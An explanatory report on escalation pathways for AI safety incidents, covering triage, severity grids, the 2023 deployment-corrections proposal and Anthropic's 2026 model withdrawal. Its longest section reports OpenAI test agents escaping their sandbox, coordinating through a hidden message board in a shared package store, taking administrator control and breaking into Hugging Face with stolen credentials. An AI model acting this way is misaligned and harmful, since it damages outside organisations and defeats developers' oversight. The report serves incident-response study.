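# How AI developers escalate serious model safety incidents between research, engineering and safety teams

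## What an escalation pathway is and who is on it

An escalation pathway is the route a warning about an AI model takes inside the company that built it, from whoever first notices a problem to the people who can assess the warning, stop the model and tell anyone harmed. Developers of foundation models (large, general models on which many different products run) need such a route because their models sometimes behave dangerously, both in testing and in public use. A model safety incident is an event in which a model's behaviour or use causes serious harm, or a real risk of it, during training, testing or deployment. An early signal is an observation that points to a possible incident before anyone knows of harm.

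The person who sees the early signal can rarely deal with it alone. A researcher reading test logs may recognize that a model has done something strange without knowing whether the machine it touched matters. The engineer who maintains that machine can disconnect it but may not know why a model would try to reach it. Neither of them can decide to tell another company that someone may have entered its systems. Even a warning that reaches the right people does not always lead to action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that an alert about OpenAI's agents reached on-call staff on June 27, 2026, and that they decided the test in progress did not need to stop. Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face.

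### One signal, from detection to review

In an invented example, a company is running an overnight evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The model is an agent, meaning that software lets it act over many steps, such as running code or opening files, while a chatbot only answers. It works inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep programs from reaching anything outside it. One task requires a file that the agent doesn't have permission to open. A researcher reading the log that evening finds that the agent came across an employee's password in a settings file and tried unsuccessfully to use it to log in to another machine.

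In this case, a person detected the incident from a log. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists automated monitoring, user complaints, regulators, the press and reviews of activity on and off OpenAI's platform as detection channels. One kind of automated monitoring is the chain-of-thought monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning and actions and flags signs of misbehaviour.

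The next step is triage, the first judgement of whether a signal is an incident, how severe it is and who should handle it. The researcher has to find out whether the password was real and whether the agent's instructions allowed it to get the file by any means. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends verifying a report before estimating its severity and urgency. It also warns against checking only the machine known to have been targeted, because the incident could continue elsewhere. For the researcher, that means checking the other test runs from the same night.

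The severity level is a grade of the incident's actual or possible harm, and it determines how fast the company responds and who does the work. The failed login did no harm, so its grade depends entirely on the harm that could have followed or still could.

Escalation means passing the incident to people with more authority or different expertise. Nelson and colleagues divide this into "escalation", which means adding resources or changing time frames, and "elevation", which means bringing in higher management. This distinction is useful because an incident may need a network specialist well before it needs a chief executive. A company can also set an escalation trigger, a condition fixed in advance that makes escalation compulsory, so that the person who found the signal does not decide whether to escalate. For example, the trigger could be that an agent used a password its task did not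 supply. The researcher then pages the on-call responder, which means sending an urgent alert to the staff member whose shift it is to answer such alerts immediately, at any hour.

Containment covers the steps that stop an incident from spreading, such as ending the run, cutting network access or locking the model weights. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Teams can be tempted to delay containment, because ending the run may destroy the chance to learn why an agent is misbehaving. Security teams face a similar dilemma with human intruders, whom they sometimes divert into a monitored environment to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues advise them to consult the legal department first, because the attacker may use the delay to compromise other systems.

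The developer notifies any affected party (a person or organisation outside the company whose systems, data or safety the incident affected) and any authority that the law names. If the machine in the invented case belonged to the developer, there may be nobody outside to notify, but the event is still worth recording. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates formal reports to government from voluntary exchange among developers, and recommends the voluntary channel for near misses.

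Someone must then approve the restart. Running the same agent on the same impossible task would recreate the conditions that led to the login attempt, so approval should depend on what has changed since. The case closes with a review of why the attempt happened and which procedures need fixing. However, Nelson and colleagues advise teams to share many of the lessons as they find them, before recovery is finished.

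### What each team knows and controls

Research teams run training and evaluations. They know what the agent was supposed to do, which safeguards were off for the test, and whether the behaviour is new. Much of their work consists of reinforcement learning runs, in which a scoring system rewards a model's better attempts at a task and the model learns to do more of whatever earned the reward. A researcher may recognize the login attempt as behaviour that an earlier run rewarded. Researchers can usually end their own runs, but doing so interrupts their work, which is a reason not to leave the decision to them alone.

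Engineering teams maintain the machines, the networks and the software that many experiments share. They know what normal traffic looks like and can disconnect or rebuild a system. Security teams investigate intrusions. They can trace where a password has been used, cancel it and preserve the evidence. Both groups may see the effects of a model's actions without realizing that a model caused them.

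Safety and alignment teams study model behaviour, especially misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or uses means that its developers did not intend. They are the best placed to say whether a failed login was a fluke or part of a pattern, but they may not be able to shut down the system the model is running on. Legal and policy staff know what the company owes to regulators, customers and other firms, and they control formal notice to outsiders. Executives have the most authority, though they see the least technical detail. According to NIST, leadership funds incident response and may reserve the highest-impact decisions for itself, such as shutting down a critical service.

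The Frontier Model Forum says the developer's technical, legal and security teams usually lead a response. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concluded in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that agents' behaviour does not always fit the existing categories of safety or security incident, and that a response can require people from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour).

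With so many people involved, a company needs to define decision rights, meaning who may stop, contain or restart an activity. Nelson and colleagues want the written policy to include these rights and to specify which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. Otherwise, an on-call responder who is fairly sure that a run is dangerous loses time looking for someone with permission to end it.

### What developers borrowed

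Little of this process is new, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to build on the staff and practices they already use for other incidents. The sequence of steps comes from cybersecurity. When NIST published the previous version of its incident response guidance in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually handle one in a day or two. In the current version, Nelson and colleagues describe frequent incidents that involve staff from across the organisation and take weeks or months to recover from. They recommend handling incidents in order of risk rather than order of arrival, because response teams never have enough people.

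On-call work owes much to site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for keeping large online services running. Its engineers staff shifts, write playbooks for common failures and assess the severity of an outage early. They also try to stop the damage before they know its cause. *Incident Response*, a chapter in a Google handbook, recommends "generic mitigations", such as undoing a recent software release, which are quick but blunt and sometimes disruptive. The chapter also describes an outage in which customers in Europe could not create new computing clusters for 6 hours and 40 minutes. The response involved on-call staff from six teams, and 41 people joined the chat channel at some point. Nobody set up a formal structure until two hours after the first engineer was paged.

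That structure comes from firefighting. The Incident Command System, which firefighters established in 1968 to manage wildfires, puts one named person in charge of each incident. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) now treats it as a standard method for every kind of hazard. In Google's version, the incident commander coordinates, an operations lead works on the fault and a communications lead keeps everyone else informed. Whoever declares the incident usually takes command at first, even if they are junior. Crume, Cepoi and colleagues note in *Incident Management Guide* that these roles do not follow the company's reporting lines. This separation is perhaps the most useful feature for an AI developer to borrow, because research, security and legal staff may have no common manager below the top of the company.

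The incident commander may change during a long incident. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic*, a training page, requires a briefing for the incoming commander and an announcement to everyone on the incident. At an AI company, as on a wildfire crew, the only person who understood the early signal may go home when their shift ends.

### Where the older methods fall short

Cybersecurity guidance assumes an attacker. Every example of an incident that Nelson and colleagues give involves one, and they define incidents in terms of threats to information systems or breaches of law and policy. A chatbot that gives a user dangerous advice may not threaten any system. OpenAI therefore keeps an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which covers identifying, grading and responding to such incidents, alongside a separate plan for cybersecurity.

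An agent that tries a password it found comes closer to the cybersecurity definition of an incident, but the usual remedies don't suit it well. Responders remove an intruder by deleting malicious software and closing stolen accounts. If the cause is the model itself, every copy with the same weights may behave the same way when it meets a similar obstacle, and ending one run doesn't stop the others. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault, which somebody has to test.

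Harm is also harder to establish before a model is released. Crume and colleagues tell engineers to base alerts on what users experience and generally to avoid alerts on a system's internal behaviour, which often has no effect on anyone. An unreleased model in a test has no users, so an alert triggered only by harm to users will come too late or never. Chain-of-thought monitors alert on internal behaviour, which goes against this advice. But Crume and colleagues allow an exception for failures that can suddenly become total, such as a service running into a hard limit on its resources, and a capable agent at the edge of its sandbox seems to fit that exception better than the general rule.

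A sign of misalignment may look like an ordinary software fault, such as a broken sandbox or wrong permissions. Because a burst of strange requests usually does have an ordinary cause, people can easily accept that explanation too soon, as happened at Google in 2017. In May, an on-call developer noticed that the company's voice assistant was fetching certain data every 30 minutes instead of once a day, and he halted the release of a new version. A colleague linked the traffic to a bug that the team already knew about, and the release resumed, but the bug accounted for only part of the traffic. On the first weekend of June, users lost half of their requests, yet the team never declared an incident. No AI was misbehaving in that case, but anyone who triages an agent's odd requests could make the same mistake. At OpenAI in July 2026, responders noticed unusual activity on an internal software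 repository and opened a security incident only after the repository had an outage.

### The same behaviour in two models

How much attention an ambiguous signal deserves depends partly on the model that produced it. Model criticality is how much is at stake with a given model, judged by its dangerous capabilities, its access to tools and how many people and systems depend on it. Nelson and colleagues list a similar factor, the criticality of the affected asset, among those that should set an incident's priority. The grid below, including its deadlines, is invented. Each cell shows who must hear of the incident and how long they have to reach a first decision.

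| Severity | Low criticality: weak chatbot without tools | Medium criticality: widely used assistant with a few approved tools | High criticality: highly capable agent that runs code and can reach a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3: odd behaviour, no harm in prospect | Research team; two weeks | Research and safety teams; one week | Safety team; next working day |
| Level 2: attempt to cross a boundary, no damage found | Safety team; five working days | Safety and engineering teams; 24 hours | Page to safety, security and research; one hour, and the run stops if they cannot clear it |
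| Level 1: serious harm, or entry into someone else's system | Safety and legal teams; same day | Page to safety, security and legal; four hours, executives informed | Page to all teams and an executive; stop the run first, then investigate |

The weak chatbot might also try to use a password, as the agent did, but it cannot log in to anything. When it cannot read a file, it writes out a login command containing a password from earlier in the conversation, and the command stays in the chat window as text. This is an attempt to cross a boundary with no damage found, so it belongs at level 2. One safety researcher looks at it some time that week and perhaps adds it to a list of things to fix in training.

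The overnight agent's failed login is also level 2, but three teams get paged and have an hour to respond because the agent can try another route while they sleep. They need to find out whether it already has, which takes the researcher's knowledge of the task and the security team's access to the login records.

Keeping the two scales apart lets a company settle a model's criticality in advance, so that during an incident somebody only has to judge severity, which depends on the event. The capability tiers in the OpenAI framework would be a reasonable starting point for criticality. In the top tier for cyber risk, a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In the second of three tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI still calls mostly exploratory, a model can reliably evade detection, including by a chain-of-thought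 monitor. During triage, a clean report from the monitor is therefore weak evidence about such a model. Capability is only part of criticality, so a research model that no customer has used can still belong in the right-hand column if it has powerful tools and a connection to shared infrastructure.

An obvious objection to the right-hand column is that it will wake people for false alarms. Crume and colleagues warn that alerts a responder cannot act on are just noise, and a team that has answered twenty false alarms will probably be slower to answer the next alert. How strict to be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm about the overnight agent ruins a night's sleep and interrupts a test, whereas a missed incident could end in a break-in at another company. For the chatbot, false alarms do more harm than missed incidents, and a one-hour deadline would waste the time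 of people who may be needed elsewhere.

A first grade is also provisional. If the security team finds that the password did work on a second machine, and that the machine belongs to a customer, the incident moves to level 1. The run stops if it hasn't already, and the legal team and an executive get a page too.

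## The 2023 proposal for withdrawing a dangerous deployed model

Withdrawing a model that customers already use can break their products, whereas ending an overnight test mostly inconveniences the people who set it up. A developer therefore needs options between leaving a deployed model alone and switching it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early full design of such options for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. A deployment correction is a restriction that the developer places on a released model because the model has done something dangerous or might do so.

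The design is now dated. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote it in September 2023, when GPT-4 was a leading model. They saw no evidence that any model could independently develop an attack as sophisticated as the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders sent malicious code to thousands of users through a software update. They modelled their four stages on 2012 incident guidance that NIST (2025) has since replaced. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a 2024 paper, treated the corrections as one part of a broader set of defences.

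O'Brien and colleagues expected some dangers to appear only after release. Testers can miss a dangerous capability, and users can extend a model that was safe at launch, for example by connecting it to new tools. In one of their hypothetical cases, a developer raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Agents built on the model used to stall a few minutes into each hour, but now they work properly, and startups sell them widely. Journalists discover that opposition forces are using the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The developer has not changed the model itself, and tests before release would probably not have revealed the problem.

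### From blocking one user to full shutdown

The authors sort corrections into five kinds. Most of the situations in the table come from their own examples.

| Correction | Example | Situation it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block an account, or admit only approved customers | One user is working with the model on a dangerous pathogen |
| Limits on frequency of access | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Agents built on the model are running a political campaign at scale |
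| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter out viral genome sequences | Many users could obtain dangerous biological designs |
| Use restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses, or stop the model from browsing the web | The model proves unreliable in critical infrastructure |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market | Attackers get past the filters faster than the developer can repair them |

A developer can combine these measures. In the invented case, the company brings back the hourly limit for most customers after the destabilisation campaign but exempts approved ones such as emergency services. The authors recommend a low threshold for mild corrections such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown, because a false alarm there does much more damage.

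Retraining a model may not remove a dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback only steers a model away from dangerous outputs. A user who gets around that training may still be able to use the capability.

Emergency shutdown is common where a fault can quickly become a catastrophe, as in nuclear reactors and stock exchanges. For an AI model, it can mean removing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, or destroying the model and its data. The developer can also keep the model offline until independent reviewers approve its return. In the proposal's second case, people use a leaked rival model to write prompts that defeat a company's filters, and the company's own model starts giving out a process for developing airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the service open to approved customers, but attackers could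 use the leaked model to hack those customers' accounts, so the company cuts off everyone.

### Who acts and who decides

O'Brien and colleagues want one team to be responsible for the whole process. They suggest a security operations centre, which typically monitors a company's systems around the clock. A trust and safety team, which handles misuse and harmful content, could do much of the work instead.

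In the preparation stage, the developer works out how its model could cause a catastrophe and which observations should trigger a response. It also writes a response plan that assigns each decision to someone. The response team includes AI developers, security, legal and communications staff, and outside experts. One suggested trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes similar skill to design. The team would then call an emergency meeting, restrict the model to safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous model.

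The proposal discusses what should influence the division of authority but doesn't recommend a particular one. A filter should block a pathogen design without waiting for a human, because the damage may be done once the text reaches the user. For decisions that need judgement, the proposal describes the Andon cord, a device from Toyota's factories that lets any worker on the line stop production. Giving this many people the power to stop a model makes it more likely that someone will act in time, but also that someone will act by mistake. The developer's plan also needs a chain of command for when top executives are unavailable.

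During monitoring, analysts gather evidence from repeated tests of the released model, automated checks on prompts and responses, outside researchers, user complaints and news reports. They sort alerts into real incidents, false alarms and approved activities that resemble incidents, such as planned security tests. A serious case goes from an analyst to the centre's director and then to the chief information security officer. Some companies might let the director call an emergency meeting directly. The developer needs to record beforehand who hosts the model and who has access to it, since some of the evidence may be on a partner's servers.

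Execution begins once the team has confirmed an incident. Security staff and other experts judge its severity, contain the damage and then look for a lasting fix, which may take much longer. The developer should also alert government agencies or other developers immediately. A later proposal, *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), would set a 24-hour limit for telling a government agency.

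In the proposal's third scenario, a decision cannot wait for executives. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of a newly released model's responses are unrelated to the user's request, and the share rises to about 30% over the next hour. When unsatisfactory responses reach 3%, an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. By 5 a.m., the security team has found that the strange responses all concern biology and concludes that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the playbook and orders an emergency shutdown without asking them. The team later learns that the model itself was hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power, because a user had told it to develop a universal antiviral.

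The team leader is right to act before knowing the cause, as Google's engineers try to do in an outage. The automatic limit is less convincing. Users see only about a tenth of the strange responses directly, so even if they marked all of those unsatisfactory, a 15% failure rate would add complaints about only 1.5% of responses. If the 3% limit applies to all responses, those complaints alone would not trigger it until the failure rate doubled to 30%. The exemption for essential customers also meant the hijacking could continue, although the strange responses those customers received helped the team work out what was wrong.

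In the recovery stage, the developer tests the repair, ideally with outside auditors, and reviews why its earlier checks missed the problem. It also explains the incident to customers and may offer refunds. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for bringing back a model shown to be capable of causing a catastrophe, and they accept that some models should never return. They call for a process to authorise a return but don't specify who should have the final say, which matters because the pressure to restore service can be strong. They recommend exceptions in contracts that promise a minimum level of availability, so that a developer doesn't rush a dangerous model back to meet the promise.

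### What it costs to switch a model off

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many other products depend on it. A shutdown could break those products, and in some industries it could cause deaths or serious economic damage. Wider use therefore increases both the number of people a model could harm and the pressure to keep it running.

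The authors propose that developers arrange fallbacks before anything goes wrong. Safety-critical customers could keep their access through an approved list, return to an earlier model, switch to ordinary software or hand the work to people. The developer would write these arrangements into its contracts and contact safety-critical customers first in an emergency. The authors admit that customers may neglect their backups and that some products won't work with a substitute. For decisions such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they think limiting the role of AI from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

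Anthropic was forced to carry out a withdrawal like this in June 2026. On June 9, it had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners. On June 12, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and attributed it to a reported jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*.

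The order called for restricting certain users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. O'Brien and colleagues had noted that some restrictions require a developer to know who its customers are, and that people who reach a model through another company's product may be hard to identify. A developer that hasn't prepared those checks may have to shut off access for everyone when it only needs to restrict some users.

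Anthropic's other models stayed available as fallbacks. According to Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*, one medical AI researcher's team dropped its plans to evaluate Fable 5 and went back to the older Opus 4.8. This is weak evidence about how much a withdrawal harms customers who depend on a model, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, as long as Galactica, and customers had had little time to build products around it.

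Anthropic brought the models back in stages. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again from June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 came back with a new filter for the reported technique, which sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

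Whether the model needed to be withdrawn is disputed. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and it objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. O'Brien and colleagues had listed disputes over what counts as a dangerous capability as an unanswered question. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common severity scale for jailbreaks. In the draft, a jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use and is easy to find.

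### Why a company might delay

A developer may hesitate to withdraw a model even when it suspects the model is dangerous. Withdrawal breaks products that customers built on the model, which damages the developer's reputation, and customers may leave for a competitor. The developer may also face legal trouble if its contracts don't allow a withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues recommend explaining the reason for the withdrawal, providing a substitute, compensating customers and writing contracts that permit restrictions. These measures would probably help with a short outage, but they would do less if the repair took months and customers rebuilt their products on another company's model.

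Competition between developers is harder to deal with. A cautious company that withdraws its model loses customers to a less cautious one. Open models may soon reach the same capabilities, which makes the withdrawal less useful in the long run. Developers in a hurry may also play down risks before release and rely on later corrections to fix what they missed.

The proposal's answers to these problems are tentative. It suggests that companies work out a common response through the Frontier Model Forum and the voluntary commitments they had recently made to the White House, and that international rules may also be necessary. A more concrete idea comes from shipping, where firms pool large losses in mutual insurance clubs. A similar club for AI developers could cover part of the cost when a member has to withdraw a model, provided its rules kept out free riders, but it would not bring back customers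 lost to a competitor.

### Models the design does not cover

The proposal works only while the developer, or a partner that will follow its decisions, controls access to the model. It does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer cannot enforce restrictions on those copies. The developer also loses control if someone steals the weights. Cloud companies could help in both situations by identifying who is running a copy on their machines and switching it off, but they cannot do this for copies that run elsewhere.

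The proposal's focus on deployed models has become a more serious limitation. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), which O'Brien also co-wrote, points out that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. According to Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, internal models may be far ahead of public ones in areas like cybersecurity. The main incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face breach, came from internal models.

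During training or testing, a developer has no customers to block and no product to take off the market. It can still limit the model's tools or cut the power, but its own staff and monitors have to detect the danger. In all three of the 2023 cases, by contrast, journalists, Twitter users, or customers rating bad responses supply at least part of the first warning. But stopping an internal run doesn't break anyone's products, so the main argument against emergency shutdown is much weaker.

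The proposal also gives little guidance on training decisions. In the antiviral case, the company cancels its planned training runs as a precaution, but the proposal includes no process for stopping a run already under way or for approving its restart. Security centre staff who mainly monitor customer traffic may not know what a normal training run looks like. The notification plan covers customers, regulators and other AI developers, so it may leave out an organisation whose systems a test agent has entered.

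## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: the warnings that were not escalated

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had seen signs of similar behaviour in May, June and early July. Each time, agents either continued the behaviour or soon resumed it.

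### The test and the shared package store

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work because it wanted to know the models' full abilities. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Many agents shared one copy of Artifactory and used it to leave notes for each other. They also found ways to make Artifactory fetch things from the internet for them.

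Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. Few employees used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a public product. Persistence was a poor fit for this test because no model had solved 198 of the tasks in OpenAI's own attempts, and some were probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up anyway, and those 198 tasks made up 93% of the ones they discussed on the message board.

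The sequence below comes from OpenAI. All times in this account are in Universal Time (UTC).

| Date | Event | Days since May 26 |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time, an internal team notices the message board and forbidden internet access | 0 |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory | 31 |
| June 27 | On-call staff investigate an alert and advise that the evaluation need not stop | 32 |
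| July 4–5 | Agents overload Artifactory; staff open a security incident and take it offline | 39–40 |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations | 42 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and build a new message board | 43 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | 46–48 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown attacker | 51 |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the evaluation | 54 |
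| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | 55 |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly | 56 |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down a leftover copy from the research model's family | 64 |

### Late May: a team notices the message board

During a training run on May 12, an agent that could not open a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. Somebody at OpenAI noticed the board about two weeks after it started. On May 26, agents used Artifactory to reach the internet. The same day, other agents went online through a separate web service that OpenAI provided for research. These agents found Hugging Face users' access tokens that were already exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging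 Face and set up a relay there for more web traffic.

Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. OpenAI does not name the team or say how its members interpreted this, whom they told, or whether they had the power to stop a training run. It is also unclear whether they noticed the activity on Hugging Face. This matters because an agent that uses strangers' access tokens on another company's site affects that company, while odd use of a shared folder is an internal matter. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May activity to the July break-in. Still, a warning on May 26 would have reached Hugging Face 46 days before OpenAI's agents entered its production systems.

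These early signals were more urgent than the same behaviour in a finished model because they came from training, which could reward the behaviour and so strengthen it. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their task as the run went on. Unauthorised data sharing between agents also rose sharply. OpenAI left the message board and the route to the internet open while the research model trained, which gave the model weeks to practise.

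OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors at the time, but they mostly covered employees' use of models for coding, and covered research work much less. Escalating the May signal therefore depended on people noticing something odd and knowing where to report it.

### June 27: on-call staff let the evaluation continue

On the evening of June 26, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator rights, and within half an hour they had created two administrator accounts. The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks the machines on a network for ways in. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary.

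OpenAI does not explain this advice. The staff may have reasoned that a hacking test is bound to set off security alarms. That might have been an adequate explanation if the sweep had been the only finding, but it doesn't explain the message board, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. The staff may have mistaken a partial explanation for a full one, as with Google's voice assistant in 2017.

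The responders also seem to have missed how far the agents had already got. The agents had controlled Artifactory since the previous evening, but according to OpenAI, staff did not find an unauthorised account until July 5. Agents began running their own code inside Artifactory on June 29.

It is unclear how much authority the on-call staff had. OpenAI writes that they "advised", which could mean that someone else made the decision, but Axios describes the decision as theirs. OpenAI mentions no escalation trigger that would have required someone else to decide, and no second opinion from the alignment or safety teams. Stopping the run would only have interrupted a test and lost some computing time. OpenAI has since written rules under which responders should pause any activity they cannot quickly show to be a false alarm.

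The first compromise of Hugging Face came 14 days after this alert. Of all the early signals, this one offered the best chance to prevent the break-in, because the people responsible for responding had already received it and correctly identified its source.

### July 5: staff repair a security flaw and restart

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. Responders investigating the outage on July 5 found an unauthorised administrator account, as well as unauthorised repositories and add-ons that could run commands. They concluded that somebody or something had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, preserved its storage as evidence and cancelled the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version online about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. On July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog.

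As an ordinary security response, this was fast and competent. The responders had the authority to disconnect a service that many experiments relied on, and did so. They treated the event as a break-in through a software flaw, so they closed the flaw and removed the shared credential that had helped the agents exploit it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused a number of evaluations in the meantime and approved their restart on July 7. Neither account identifies who approved the restart or what conditions they set.

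The repair held for less than 47 hours. Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory by another route. Later that day they made a new message board by creating folders and writing messages in the folder names. The responders had fixed the software and erased the old messages, but they had left the other cause of the incident in place. OpenAI was still running the same research model, which had trained while agents were cooperating through the old board.

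### Why the response leaders did not know about the board

On June 27, response staff knew that agents in an evaluation were using a message board. According to OpenAI, neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' messages was apparent on July 5 and 6 to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Those leaders were therefore handling a takeover of Artifactory without knowing what their own staff had learned about it eight days earlier.

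OpenAI has not said how this happened. One possibility is that the June finding was not passed to the next shift because there was no open incident to hand over once the on-call staff had advised that the run could continue. Alternatively, the July responders may have known about the board but left it out of their briefings because an unauthorised administrator seemed far more serious. It is also possible that nobody who saw the board understood it. A security engineer may have seen it as untidy misuse of a file store, while an alignment researcher would more likely have noticed that agents OpenAI had tried to isolate had found each other and started working together.

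The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the finding was lost between shifts, OpenAI needed a record that stayed open after the alert was closed. If the responders left it out, OpenAI needed a rule about what leaders must be told before they approve a restart. If nobody understood the board, it needed someone from alignment in triage. All three explanations may be partly true. June 27 was a Saturday and July 5 was the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend, so a small or changing shift may have contributed, but OpenAI has published nothing about staffing.

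If the leaders had known about the board, they would at least have had a reason to doubt the repair. On June 26, agents had begun using it to share instructions for making Artifactory send requests on their behalf, so a trick that one agent discovered was available to the others. Closing a single flaw offers less protection against agents that share their discoveries, and the leaders might have looked for other hidden channels before letting the evaluations resume. However, the on-call staff knew about the board on June 27 and let the run continue. Besides knowing about the board, someone had to understand what it meant and have the authority to keep the evaluations paused.

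OpenAI's account shows that staff saw the behaviour at least three times before the break-in, that the June responders identified both the evaluation and the board, and that cybersecurity evaluations resumed four days before the first compromise. It doesn't state what severity level, if any, staff gave each event, or whether anyone used the AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders and a committee of its board of directors that oversees safety and security. The account describes both as reviewers of the investigation and the fixes, but doesn't indicate that either heard about the agents before July 20.

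OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but only "with the benefit of hindsight". That seems fair for the May sighting, since a few notes in a shared folder don't obviously point to a break-in at another company. It is less convincing for June 27, because by then the responders knew that agents were using a shared service to move through the network. OpenAI calls its report technical and says it is still reviewing its response process. Outsiders may get answers sooner through legal action. Axios reported that in late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

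### July 8–17: the break-in goes unnoticed at OpenAI

Nothing alerted OpenAI's staff from July 8 until after the attack ended, so they had no decision to make. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring systems failed to warn the researchers running the evaluation. The company learned of the break-in about a week after it happened.

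On July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. At 04:38 on July 11, an agent got internal data, including credentials, from a Hugging Face server. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from a single server to administrator-level access in several clusters. They also took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base for the attack. They kept stolen credentials in a user's account on an unnamed storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.

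Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access on July 13. A large share of the agents had already stopped at about 01:30 on July 12, including the ones that had been coordinating the others. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended those runs, but they could not identify it. OpenAI does not claim to have stopped the runs deliberately, and it did not yet know about the attack.

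Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff took the break-in for another company's problem. An employee who knew that agents had been using Hugging Face tokens in May might have asked whether OpenAI was the source. Hugging Face's investigation found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory, but it is unclear whether it had done so by July 17.

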